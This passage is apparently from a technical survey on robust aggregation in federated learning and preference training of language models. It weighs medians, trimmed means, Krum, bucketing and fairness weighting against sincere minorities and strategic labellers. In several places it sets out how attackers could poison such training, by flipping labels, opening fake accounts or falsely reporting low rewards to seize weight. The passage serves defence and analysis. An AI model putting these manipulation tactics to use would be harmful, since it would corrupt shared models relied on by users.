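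Forty attackers among 1,040 users make up exactly this share. They can rate the same topic the opposite way, which leaves the server with 40 users on each side and 960 who don't rate it, and those 960 do nothing to protect the patients. In general, aggregation reaches its breakdown point for such a topic when there are as many attackers as honest users who rate it, however many other users the system has.

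In experiments, robust rules also fail when well under half of the clients are attackers. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest clients and between one and nine attackers. Each client had images of only one digit, and the attackers reversed their gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum and both medians failed once more than a quarter of the clients were attackers, even though the server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to a $B$ of about 1.4. The experiment used atypical data and tested only some rules, so it doesn't show that every rule would fail at a quarter.

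Heterogeneity also raises the error of robust rules outside model training. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors put different sets of queries to a language model and combined their results to estimate how unequally it treats groups of people. Three adversaries took part for every ten honest auditors. As the honest auditors' queries differed more, the error rose to as much as 0.25 with the median and 0.21 with the trimmed mean. A method designed for this kind of audit kept the error between about 0.02 and 0.05, so a server may be able to do much better than these rules on a particular task.

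### An exception for atypical data

Honest clients can have very different data and still agree on a model that suits them all. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the otherwise unavoidable error can then disappear. Their condition amounts to $G = 0$, meaning that every honest client's gradient is zero at the best shared model. A model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data can meet this condition. As training approaches that model, the honest updates shrink together, and an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. The share of attackers still has to be small enough for the given $B$.

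Clients with different digits can meet the condition, since one model can learn all ten. But no model, however large, can meet it for users who want opposite answers to the same prompt, because their updates still conflict at the best compromise and $G$ stays above zero. The exception could cover these users only if the model received information about who was asking or kept a separate part for each user. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parts because, with a single shared model, the server can't distinguish honest heterogeneity from attacks.

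### A small error can hide an ignored group

These are worst-case results, and the unavoidable error is often small. With one attacker among 100 clients, the minimum error in the opening example falls from 0.111Δ to 0.010Δ. If honest users disagree only mildly, Δ is small. The theorems also do not rule out a server recognising many attackers, such as the one who sent −10 in the ten-user example.

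The total error in a large model can look worse than it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and a model has a trillion parameters, no rule can guarantee a squared error below about a million. They assume the length of an update grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a typical value in the update is around 1. A squared error of a million, spread evenly over a trillion parameters, is an error of about 0.001 in each. An attacker could concentrate the damage on fewer parameters, but the total alone doesn't show that the model would be useless.

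As the ten-user example showed, a rule can satisfy its guarantee and still ignore a minority. The resulting error can also be very small. With 90 users at −1, ten at +1 and no attackers, the honest average is −0.8. A server that outputs −1 ignores the ten users completely, but its squared error is only 0.2² = 0.04.

The trimmed mean returns −1 here and ignores ten honest users, even though it has the best possible robustness coefficient. The heterogeneity of these users is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, and the trimmed mean's squared error is 0.04, or 1/9 of that. Chen and colleagues list 1/9 as the smallest possible coefficient for a server that guards against ten attackers among 100 clients when none are present, and they list the trimmed mean as achieving it.

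The ratio does not depend on how far the ten are from the majority. If they send +1,000 instead of +1, the squared error and the heterogeneity grow by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1/9. More generally, when $m$ users differ from an otherwise unanimous majority, ignoring them gives a ratio of $m/(n-m)$. The best possible guarantee permits this ratio for any $m$ up to the assumed number of attackers.

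Researchers who study these guarantees tend to assume this. Bareilles and colleagues set aside the case in which $n - f$ clients agree exactly, because "any reasonable aggregation rule should output the common value". This makes sense when the clients are measuring the same thing, but when they are reporting what they want, agreement among 90 of them is no evidence that the other ten are insincere.

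### How many honest users a rule can protect

A different kind of guarantee would promise influence to individual users instead of a small average error. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) required the final answer to be the best one for some weighted mix of the honest participants, with no weight for attackers, and asked how many honest participants could be guaranteed a weight above zero.

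Suppose ten participants each want a parameter to be as close as possible to a preferred value, and up to three may be attackers. Their preferred values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 9 and 10. If the participants who prefer 8, 9 and 10 are attackers, the answer has to lie between 1 and 4, because no mix of the honest participants' preferences would give a value outside that range. If those who prefer 1, 2 and 3 are attackers, it has to lie between 4 and 10. The participants computing the answer can't tell which case is true, and only 4 is acceptable in both.

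Now suppose the participants at 1, 2 and 3 are honest. Each of them would pull the answer below 4, and no other honest participant would pull it above 4. So 4 is the best answer for a weighted mix only if all three have zero weight. In general, if a method must withstand f attackers, up to f honest participants can lose all influence. Su and Vaidya also gave algorithms that protect all the others, so no more than f have to lose it.

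Their participants communicate with one another without a server, but the count is the same when there is a server. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019) reports that, with $n$ clients of which $f$ are attackers, a server can give at least $n - 2f$ honest clients a weight clearly above zero when there is a single parameter. With ten clients and three attackers, that is four of the seven honest clients. The paper calls it an open problem to determine what honest clients would need to have in common for the server to give them all equal weight.

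Giving unusual users equal weight would remove the bias against them, but a small minority would still get little of what it wants from a shared model. If 90 honest users want −1 and ten want +1, their exact average is −0.8, which is 1.8 away from what each of the ten wants. If the server ignored the ten, the distance would be 2.

### The odds that a flagged user is an attacker

An operator can't learn from the worst-case theorems how often a rejected user is honest, because that depends on how many sincere dissenters and attackers there are. Suppose a system has 10,000 users, including 100 sincere dissenters and 20 attackers who behave exactly like them, for instance by flipping labels on the topic the dissenters care about. If a filter flags all 120, five out of six flagged users are honest.

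A less strict filter doesn't improve the proportion. If it flags only half of the users who behave this way, it will flag on average 10 attackers and 50 dissenters, which is still one attacker for every five dissenters. Yet a filter that flags all 120 and nobody else could look very accurate in a test, because it classifies 99% of the 10,000 users correctly.

To do better, the operator needs evidence that attackers produce more often than sincere dissenters do. Bayes' rule shows how much:

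$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{honest})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the evidence is to come from an attacker. Before any further evidence, the odds that one of the 120 is an attacker are 20 to 100, or 1/5. To be 90% confident, the operator needs odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be 9 × 5 = 45. Higher confidence requires much stronger evidence:

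| Confidence that the user is an attacker | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 45 |
| 95% | 95 |
| 99% | 495 |

When attackers behave exactly like sincere dissenters, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does any number of votes combined. Evidence from outside the updates may have a higher ratio. For example, an account registration pattern found among 90% of attackers but only 2% of sincere dissenters would have a ratio of 45.

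The evidence required also depends on how many sincere dissenters and attackers there are, which the operator rarely knows. With 20 sincere dissenters and 100 attackers, five out of six flagged users would be attackers, and a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would be enough for 90% confidence. The updates can look the same in both situations, even though some of the 120 people are honest in one and malicious in the other.

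An operator might reasonably reject all 120 users even if 100 of them are honest. Rejecting everyone does less harm in total if accepting one attacker does more than five times as much harm as rejecting one honest user. That could be true when the attackers are promoting a dangerous treatment, but it is hard to believe in a dispute about answer length. The calculation also treats the rejections of honest users as 100 separate losses. If those users all belong to one community, rejecting them removes that community's view from the model, which may be worse than losing the same number of users at random.

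## Users who exaggerate, and the case for the median

If an aggregation rule rewards exaggeration, honest users have a reason to stop reporting honestly. The strongest argument for the median is that it removes this reward.

Suppose three users want a chatbot's formality set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the server takes the mean, honest reports give 0.5. The third user can get 0.9 by reporting 2.1, because (0.2 + 0.4 + 2.1)/3 = 0.9. The first user can then get 0.2 by reporting −1.9, the third has to report 4.2 to get back to 0.9, and the reports keep getting more extreme. If the server only accepts reports between 0 and 1, they settle at 0, 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.4.

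The median of the honest reports is also 0.4, and it stays there no matter how far above 0.4 the third user's report is. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, explain why with the example of a shared thermostat. Someone who wants a temperature above the median can't raise the median by asking for an even higher temperature, and asking for one below the median can only lower it.

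With an even number of users, the server has to take one of the two middle values, because averaging them can reward exaggeration. In the ten-user example, averaging 0.9 and 1.0 gave a median of 0.95. The user who wanted 0.9 could have got exactly that by reporting 0.8.

### Robust rules that still reward lying

A trimmed mean limits exaggeration but doesn't remove the reward for it. If five users want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the server drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, the result is 0.4. The user who wants 0.6 can raise the result to about 0.53 by reporting 1.

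A dissenter can even gain under Multi-Krum by pretending to agree with the majority. In the ten-user example, with three assumed attackers, the version that keeps $n - \hat f$ updates dropped both dissenters at −1 and returned 1.0. If one of them had sent 0.75 instead, Multi-Krum would have kept that update, dropped the majority user at 1.2 and returned 0.94, which is closer to the −1 that the dissenter wants.

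With more than one parameter, a user can also gain by lying under the geometric median. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) proved that for any factor, however large, some arrangement of users lets one of them bring the result that many times closer to their wish by lying. Large gains require unusual arrangements. When there are many users and their positions come independently from a smooth distribution, the distribution's shape limits the possible gain.

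A user who lies gains most by moving their report towards the line along which the other users disagree most. If everyone did this, the reports would converge on that line and users would lose their influence over everything else. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem if users care about each parameter separately.

Even the ordinary median encourages honesty only if users want the result to be close to what they actually prefer. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers labellers who instead want the server to adopt whatever they report. These labellers have a reason to report what they expect the median to be, so those with unusual preferences would hide their views. A platform that paid labellers for matching the consensus might create the same incentive.

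### What the median can't register

The numbers in the formality example were settings that users wanted, but in a reward model they can be weights that record how strongly users like or dislike a feature of the answers. Suppose nine users find warnings about drug interactions slightly annoying and give them a weight of −0.5, while a tenth user, who takes several medicines, gives them 6. The mean is (9 × (−0.5) + 6)/10 = 0.15, so a chatbot trained to maximise the users' average reward would include the warnings. The median is −0.5, so a chatbot trained on the median would leave them out, even if the tenth user's weight were 6,000.

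This loss comes with removing the reward for exaggeration. If a user with a weight of 6 could outvote nine users with mild objections, a user whose true weight was 0.1 could do the same by reporting 6.

A modified median can at least reflect the size of a minority. Caragiannis and colleagues build on a 1980 theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about rules that treat all users alike and stay within the range of their reports. Such a rule gives nobody a reason to lie only if it is the median of the $n$ reports and $n - 1$ fixed numbers, called phantoms. Suppose seven users want 0 and three want 1. The ordinary median is 0, but with phantoms at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the median of all 19 numbers is 0.3, the same as the mean.

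Phantoms can greatly reduce the worst-case error. Caragiannis and colleagues measured how well truthful rules estimate the average wish of a large population when every wish lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary median's squared error can reach 1/4, when just over half of the users want 0 and the rest want 1. The best truthful rules have a squared error of at most 1/16 in the limit of many users, and evenly spaced phantoms achieve this. But the server needs the range of wishes in advance. For normally distributed wishes, the ordinary median already does well, with a squared error about 1.57 times that of the mean.

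### One strategic labeller

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied exaggeration in preference training itself. In their model, each of $k$ labellers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and a strategic labeller answers comparisons as if they had different weights. Let $J_i(D_i, D_{-i})$ be the true value to labeller $i$ of the model trained on their own answers $D_i$ and everyone else's answers $D_{-i}$. A training method is strategyproof if, for every labeller and whatever the others answer,

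$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(D_i^{\text{honest}}, D_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(D_i^{\text{other}}, D_{-i})\big]$$

where $D_i^{\text{other}}$ stands for answers based on any other weights. If lying can gain a labeller at most $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof.

A method that maximises the labellers' total reward fails this test. Suppose response A has features (½, ½) and response B has features (¾, 0). One labeller cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Response A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the method chooses A, which is worth ½ to each labeller. If the first labeller answers as if their weights were (1, −1), A's apparent total falls to ½ and the method chooses B. The first labeller then gets ¾ and the second gets nothing.

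Maximising the reward of the worst-off labeller doesn't solve the problem, because a labeller can pretend to be worse off than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against this method if the second labeller's weights are (½, ½).

The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten labellers each get about 0.1 from response A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Response B also scores highly on a feature nobody cares about, such as the number of emojis. The eleventh labeller claims to love emojis just enough to raise B's apparent total above A's. B is then chosen, and the true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The claim would not have affected a median of the weights, because the other ten labellers give emojis a weight of zero.

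Users can also benefit from lying in ordinary preference training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this training as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Someone who wants response A to rank above its close rival B can vote for a weak response C over B, even if they think B is better.

### The price of making lies useless

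Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, meaning the labellers' average reward. With five labellers, the limit is 20%, however many comparisons each answers.

The proof turns preference training into an election:

1. Each response is a candidate and each labeller a voter. A labeller gets a reward of 1 from their favourite response, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest.
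2. If the training method is strategyproof, choosing the winner with it gives a strategyproof voting rule.
3. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that a strategyproof voting rule without randomness either has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or can only ever elect one of at most two candidates.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the others' favourite is the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favourite has a total reward of about 1, while the others' favourite has a total of almost $k$.
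5. A rule limited to two candidates does even worse when everyone's top two choices are other candidates.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. By a related theorem, a strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice. That compromise is worth almost 1 to everyone, but a randomly chosen dictator will pick their own favourite, which is worth about 1 to them and almost nothing to the others.

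### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model's possible behaviours can look like. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable):

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller answered with.
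3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for every feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives the set of possible medians.
4. Choose the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, so it avoids behaviour that looks good only because of estimation errors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

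$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large when labeller $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave, and $\kappa^*$ measures the same problem for the best model only. Quadrupling $n$ halves the limit on the gain from lying.

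The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term is less reliable. The proof assumes that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their mean as more labellers take part. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but the guarantee fails when a minority cares far more than the majority. If 90% of labellers give drug warnings a weight of −0.5 and 10% give them 6, the median is −0.5 and the mean is 0.15 however many labellers there are, so the method leaves out warnings that would raise average welfare.

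Labellers may still exaggerate under this method, but this does no harm. A labeller who likes a feature might overstate how much, which can only help prevent estimation errors from reversing their preference, while pretending to dislike the feature could only hurt them.

### When features can't be chosen separately

These guarantees depend on the assumption that the achievable combinations of average feature values form a box, so the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so in effect a separate majority vote decides each feature.

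Without the box, a labeller can gain by lying when scores use the median. Responses A and B again have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0), and three labellers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45. The first labeller prefers B, valuing it at 0.75 and A at 0.7. If they report a weight of 0 for the second feature, its median falls to 0.2 and A's score falls to 0.4, so B wins.

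In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations a model can achieve when each prompt has two possible responses. These combinations form a zonotope, a shape made by adding together line segments, one for each prompt. Each segment points in the direction in which the prompt's two responses differ, so the shape is a box of the required kind only if the two responses to every prompt differ in a single feature. Real choices rarely meet this condition. Two patients waiting for a kidney usually differ in several ways, and so do two chatbot answers, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

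Voting on each prompt separately is strategyproof without the box. The server counts how many people prefer each response, and an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. The model could always give the majority's choice, which is a median of votes, or answer each prompt as a randomly chosen person would. With random choice, a 10% minority gets its preferred answer 10% of the time. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ limit, because the proof of that limit relies on prompts with at least three possible responses.

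Both versions ignore how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the random version can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a small group cares strongly about something that the majority mildly opposes. They tested it on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss was limited on all four datasets because none of them had this pattern. On the kidney and food questions, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they held their preferences.

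Ignoring strength may therefore do little harm on average for many questions. But even on the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some were worse off than if the model had chosen between the responses at random. This also happened when the model maximised total welfare, so a strategyproof rule was not the only cause.

### Why the mean is not a safe ideal either

The case against the median compares it with the mean of people's true rewards, but a developer may be unable to find that mean even if everyone is honest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved this for populations with two equally common types of user. The table shows three such populations that compare responses A and B. A positive gap means that a type gives B the higher reward:

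| Gap for the first type | Gap for the second type | Share of choices for B | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 6.91 | −0.69 | 66.7% | 3.11 |
| 13.82 | −0.69 | 66.7% | 6.56 |

All three populations choose B two thirds of the time, so no training method can use these choices to tell them apart. Once a type chooses B almost every time, an even larger gap barely changes its answers but keeps raising the mean. Any reward a method infers from the 66.7% can therefore be wrong by any amount.

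The pooled choices can also point in the opposite direction from the mean. In the drug-warning example, if all ten users label equally often, they choose the answer with warnings about 44% of the time. A standard reward model would therefore score warnings negatively, although the users' mean weight on warnings is positive.

The proof by Procaccia and colleagues assumes that the developer doesn't know who made each choice and has only two responses to compare. With enough different responses, the developer may be able to identify the types. A developer who can match choices to people can also estimate each person's weights separately, as the Pessimistic Median of MLEs does.

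Even these separate estimates measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Someone who picks the answer with warnings 99.8% of the time gets a weight of about 6, whether the warnings protect their life or they just have a firm preference for caution. A user who only slightly prefers warnings can get at least as high a weight by choosing them every time.

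## Changing the weight each user gets

A server that trains one shared model can keep every user and change how much each one counts, instead of taking the plain mean or discarding outliers. Some methods blend updates before filtering them, some cap each user's influence, and some give extra weight to users whom the model serves badly.

### Mixing updates before filtering them

Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed for clients with different data, works as follows:

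1. The server shuffles the $n$ updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each.
3. It averages each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

Averages of $s$ randomly chosen honest updates resemble one another more than the original updates do. The sum of $s$ such updates has about $s$ times the variance of one update, and dividing it by $s$ divides its variance by $s^2$. The squared differences between honest averages are therefore about $s$ times smaller, which leaves fewer outliers for the aggregation rule to reject.

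The drawback is that one attacker corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If $f$ attackers land in different buckets, they corrupt $f$ of the $n/s$ bucket averages, so the corrupted share rises from $f/n$ to $sf/n$.

Suppose there are 20 clients. Fourteen honest ones send 1, four sincere dissenters send −1 and two attackers send −10. The honest average is 0.56, but the median is 1, so the dissenters have no influence. If the server instead shuffles the clients into buckets of two and averages each bucket, the variance among honest contributions falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The attackers affect two of the ten buckets, unless they share one (a 1 in 19 chance). The median of the bucket averages is 0 in 35% of shuffles, 0.5 in 52% and 1 in 13%, which averages 0.39. Because the server shuffles again at every step, the result over many steps is about 0.16 below the honest average, whereas the ordinary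 median is 0.44 above it.

As buckets get larger, the share of averages that attackers can taint quickly becomes dangerous. With buckets of four, they can taint two of the five averages, and the median is then the lowest of the three clean ones. With buckets of five, they can taint two of four, and the median's guarantee no longer holds. The proof for Krum requires the tainted share to stay below a quarter, so in this example the server can't use buckets larger than two.

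Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing in pairs on the clients with rare digits, again without attackers. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6% with the coordinate-wise median, from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median and from 89.9% to 93.3% with Krum. These clients had atypical data, but where preferences conflict, bucketing can only move the result closer to the honest average.

Bucketing helps little in very small federations. With four hospitals, one of them an attacker, pairing leaves two averages, one of which includes the attacker's update. With six hospitals, two of them attackers, pairing leaves three averages, and in 80% of shuffles two of them include an attacker's update. Hospital federations like those Malkani audited are about this size.

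Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Chen and colleagues apply before Krum, avoids bucketing's shuffle by averaging each update with those nearest to it, $n - \hat f$ updates in all. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the method and criticised bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can leave the server very vulnerable. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the proven limit on the error shrinks towards zero as attackers become rarer, which it doesn't do for Krum or either median used alone.

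In the 20-client example with two assumed attackers, the 18 updates nearest to any honest client's are the 18 honest ones. Every honest client's mixed update is therefore 0.56, and the median or Krum returns exactly the honest average. This result depends on how many attackers the operator assumes. With three, four or five, the median returns 0.65, 0.75 or 0.87. With six, it returns 1, because each majority client has 13 like-minded neighbours and the majority's mixed updates therefore include no dissenters.

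The attackers can also displace some dissenters by sending +2 instead of −10, which is closer to the majority's updates than the dissenters' updates are. Each majority client's 18 nearest updates then include both attackers and only two of the four dissenters, and the median returns 0.89 even though the operator assumed the right number of attackers.

### Why a median is unsafe on items few people rate

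In the rare-disease example, the 40 patients had no effect on the median because everyone else's silence counted as a zero. A server that collects ratings of individual answers can leave silent users out. But if only one person has rated an answer, both the median and the mean equal that person's rating, so an attacker can look for answers that no honest user has rated and give them any score.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied this problem for platforms with far more items than anyone can rate. They don't try to identify attackers. Instead, they require that no single voter matter too much. A voting method is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if, for every set of scores $\theta$, every voter $n$ and every item $a$,

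$$\big|\text{Vote}_a(\theta) - \text{Vote}_a(\theta \text{ without voter } n)\big| \le L$$

The operator chooses $L$. If $L$ is 0.1, removing any one voter changes an item's score by at most 0.1, whatever that voter reported.

A small change to the median is enough to meet this condition. The quadratically regularised median of an item's scores $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ is

$$\text{QrMed}_L = \arg\min_z \; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} |z - \theta_i|$$

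The sum alone would give the ordinary median, with each voter pulling on the score with a strength of 1. The added term pulls the score back towards zero with a strength of $z/L$. If $L$ is 0.1 and a single voter reports 1,000, the two pulls balance at a score of 0.1. Ten voters who all report 1 can bring the score to 1. With many voters, this estimator behaves like a median, so it also ignores a minority.

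The second estimator, the Lipschitz-robustified mean, treats a minority better:

1. The server computes the quadratically regularised median with $L/4$ in place of $L$ and uses it as a centre.
2. It moves any score more than $LN/4$ from the centre to that distance, where $N$ is the number of people who rated the item.
3. It averages the results.

Suppose that 70% of an item's raters give it 0 and 30% give it 1, and that $L$ is 0.1. The centre is 0, and the results are:

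| Raters | Clipping distance | Ordinary median | Lipschitz-robustified mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The clipping distance grows with the number of raters, so the server clips nobody once enough people take part. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the centre does too, and no score can be more than 2Δ away from it. The clipping distance reaches 2Δ when $N = 8\Delta/L$, and with at least that many raters the result is the exact mean. For scores between −1 and 1, 80 raters are always enough.

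The cap still holds with a clipping distance that large because averaging divides each rater's effect by the number of raters, $N$. A rater at the clipping distance moves the average away from the centre by at most $LN/4$ divided by $N$, or $L/4$. The rest of the cap covers the shift in the centre and the clipping distance when a rater joins or leaves. Centred clipping limits clients' updates in a similar way, but its radius is fixed, so a client's largest possible effect shrinks as more clients join.

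Users can still gain by exaggerating under this method. With 100 raters and $L = 0.1$, a user whose true score is 1 can report 2.5 and count two and a half times as much. A fixed scale stops people from reporting scores beyond its ends, but someone whose true score is 0.3 can still report 1.

### One attacker with many accounts

The cap applies to each account, and an attacker can open many. Under Lipschitz resilience, $F$ malicious accounts can move a score by at most $F \times L$. If $L = 0.1$ and nobody else has rated an item, one account that reports a huge number gives the item a score of 0.05, and each further account adds 0.05. Twenty accounts can lift the score to 1. Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years, so opening twenty would not be hard.

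Lowering the cap $L$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 20 to 200, but it also reduces the influence of small honest groups. If 40 patients are the only people to rate an answer about their disease and all of them give it 1, its score is 1 with $L = 0.1$ but 0.2 with $L = 0.01$. The method can't give the patients more weight than the fake accounts, because it uses only the scores and the number of accounts.

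A popular item's score is the exact mean, so fake accounts have the same weight as real ones. If 1,000 honest users average 0 and an attacker adds 100 accounts that report 1, the score rises to 0.09. That increase may be acceptable for a film rating but not for advice about a drug.

### Giving more weight to users the model serves badly

A cap leaves a small group with a small say, while fairness-weighted training can give it a larger one. In q-fair federated learning, the server minimises

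$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{F_i(\theta)^{q+1}}{q+1}$$

where $F_i$ is the model's loss on client $i$'s data and $m$ is the number of clients. The gradient of each term is $F_i^q \nabla F_i$, which is why clients multiply their updates by $F_i^q$. With $q = 0$ this is ordinary training.

In the disputed-pair example, where nine users preferred response A and one preferred B, training with the plain mean stopped at a predicted 90% for A. With $q = 1$, it stops at about 71%, where the dissenter's loss is 1.24 and each majority user's is 0.34, so the dissenter's multiplier is 3.7 times as large. With a very large $q$, only the worst-served user would matter, which would push the prediction towards 50% and give the dissenter as much influence as the other nine users together.

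That may be too much weight even for a sincere dissenter. A label-flipping attacker would get the same weight, since the attacker's labels produce the same loss.

### Fairness weighting in federated preference training

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) applied the idea to language models and groups of people with different opinions. It treated each country in the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys as a client. The model had to predict how a typical group would answer a survey question, or rank the possible answers. Each country scored the model's output against its own opinions and sent the server only that score, or reward, rather than parameter updates. The server combined the rewards into one number and trained the model on it.

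The researchers compared four ways to combine the rewards: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive method that favours countries with low past rewards. The differences were small and inconsistent. When they trained the model to rank answers using the Borda score, which gives more credit for getting the top places right, the adaptive method scored higher on average than plain averaging (0.61 against 0.58), but its worst-served country scored slightly lower (0.45 against 0.47). The researchers acknowledge that opinions in this dataset may be fairly easy to reconcile.

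A refined version did better. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running record $h_g$ of each group's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest average reward. The group's weight is then

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

If three groups have records of 0.8 and a fourth has 0.6, the fourth gets 71% of the weight and the others about 10% each. The server combines the current rewards $r_g$ of the $N$ groups as

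$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are almost equal.

The tests used three small language models and two sets of survey opinions, one by country and one by American demographic group. The table shows the worst-served group's Borda score on the ranking task:

| Opinions | Model | Average | Lowest reward only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
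| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group, comes from the first row. The gains for American groups are much smaller, and two of the three models did better when trained on the lowest reward alone.

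These results concern atypical preferences rather than atypical data, which is rare in this literature. But the "preferences" were another model's predictions of how each group would answer, and the groups were whole countries or demographic categories, so the tests provide little evidence about unusual individuals. APPA also beat averaging on the average score in all three country rows. Averaging directly optimizes that score, so part of APPA's advantage probably comes from more effective training rather than a fairer division of influence.

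### Attackers can claim to be badly served

These tests included no attackers. Under APPA's formula, a hostile group could take over the training by falsely reporting a reward of zero for nearly every response and slightly more for the few it wants to promote. Its record would stay near zero, and if three honest groups had records of 0.8, it would get more than 99% of the weight.

The same trick works when the server weights clients by their reported loss. Suppose nine honest clients each have a loss of 0.5 and an attacker claims a loss of 5. With weights proportional to loss, the attacker gets 5/9.5, or 53% of the total, compared with 10% under equal weights. When clients multiply their own updates, the attacker can send a larger update without reporting a loss at all.

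Capping the weights would limit the damage, but also the help for clients who really are badly served. *FedPCA* (2025) notes that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary clients, so fairness weighting amplifies the errors along with the rare data, and a defence that down-weights high losses suppresses both. *DFedReweighting* (2025) supports fairness and defence in a single framework, but as separate settings, so the operator has to pick one. The fairness setting reweights clients by how well the model performs for them, to make accuracy more even, and the defence setting gives almost no weight to updates with unusually high loss.

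### Combining fairness weights with screening by size

*H-nobs* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to get both fairness and robustness by adding a simple filter to q-fair training. The server drops a fixed share of the updates, starting with the longest, and averages the rest. Any attacker's update that remains is at most as long as the longest honest one, which limits the harm it can do.

They tested the method on a spam filter with 20 clients, eight of whom had only spam and twelve only legitimate mail. The table shows accuracy and, as a measure of unfairness, the variance of accuracy across clients, with no attackers present:

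| $q$ | Accuracy, no screening | Variance, no screening | Accuracy, longest 20% dropped | Variance, longest 20% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 480 | 92.5 | 396 |
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 405 | 92.3 | 368 |
| 1 | 91.3 | 269 | 91.9 | 331 |
| 2 | 86.9 | 156 | 89.0 | 243 |

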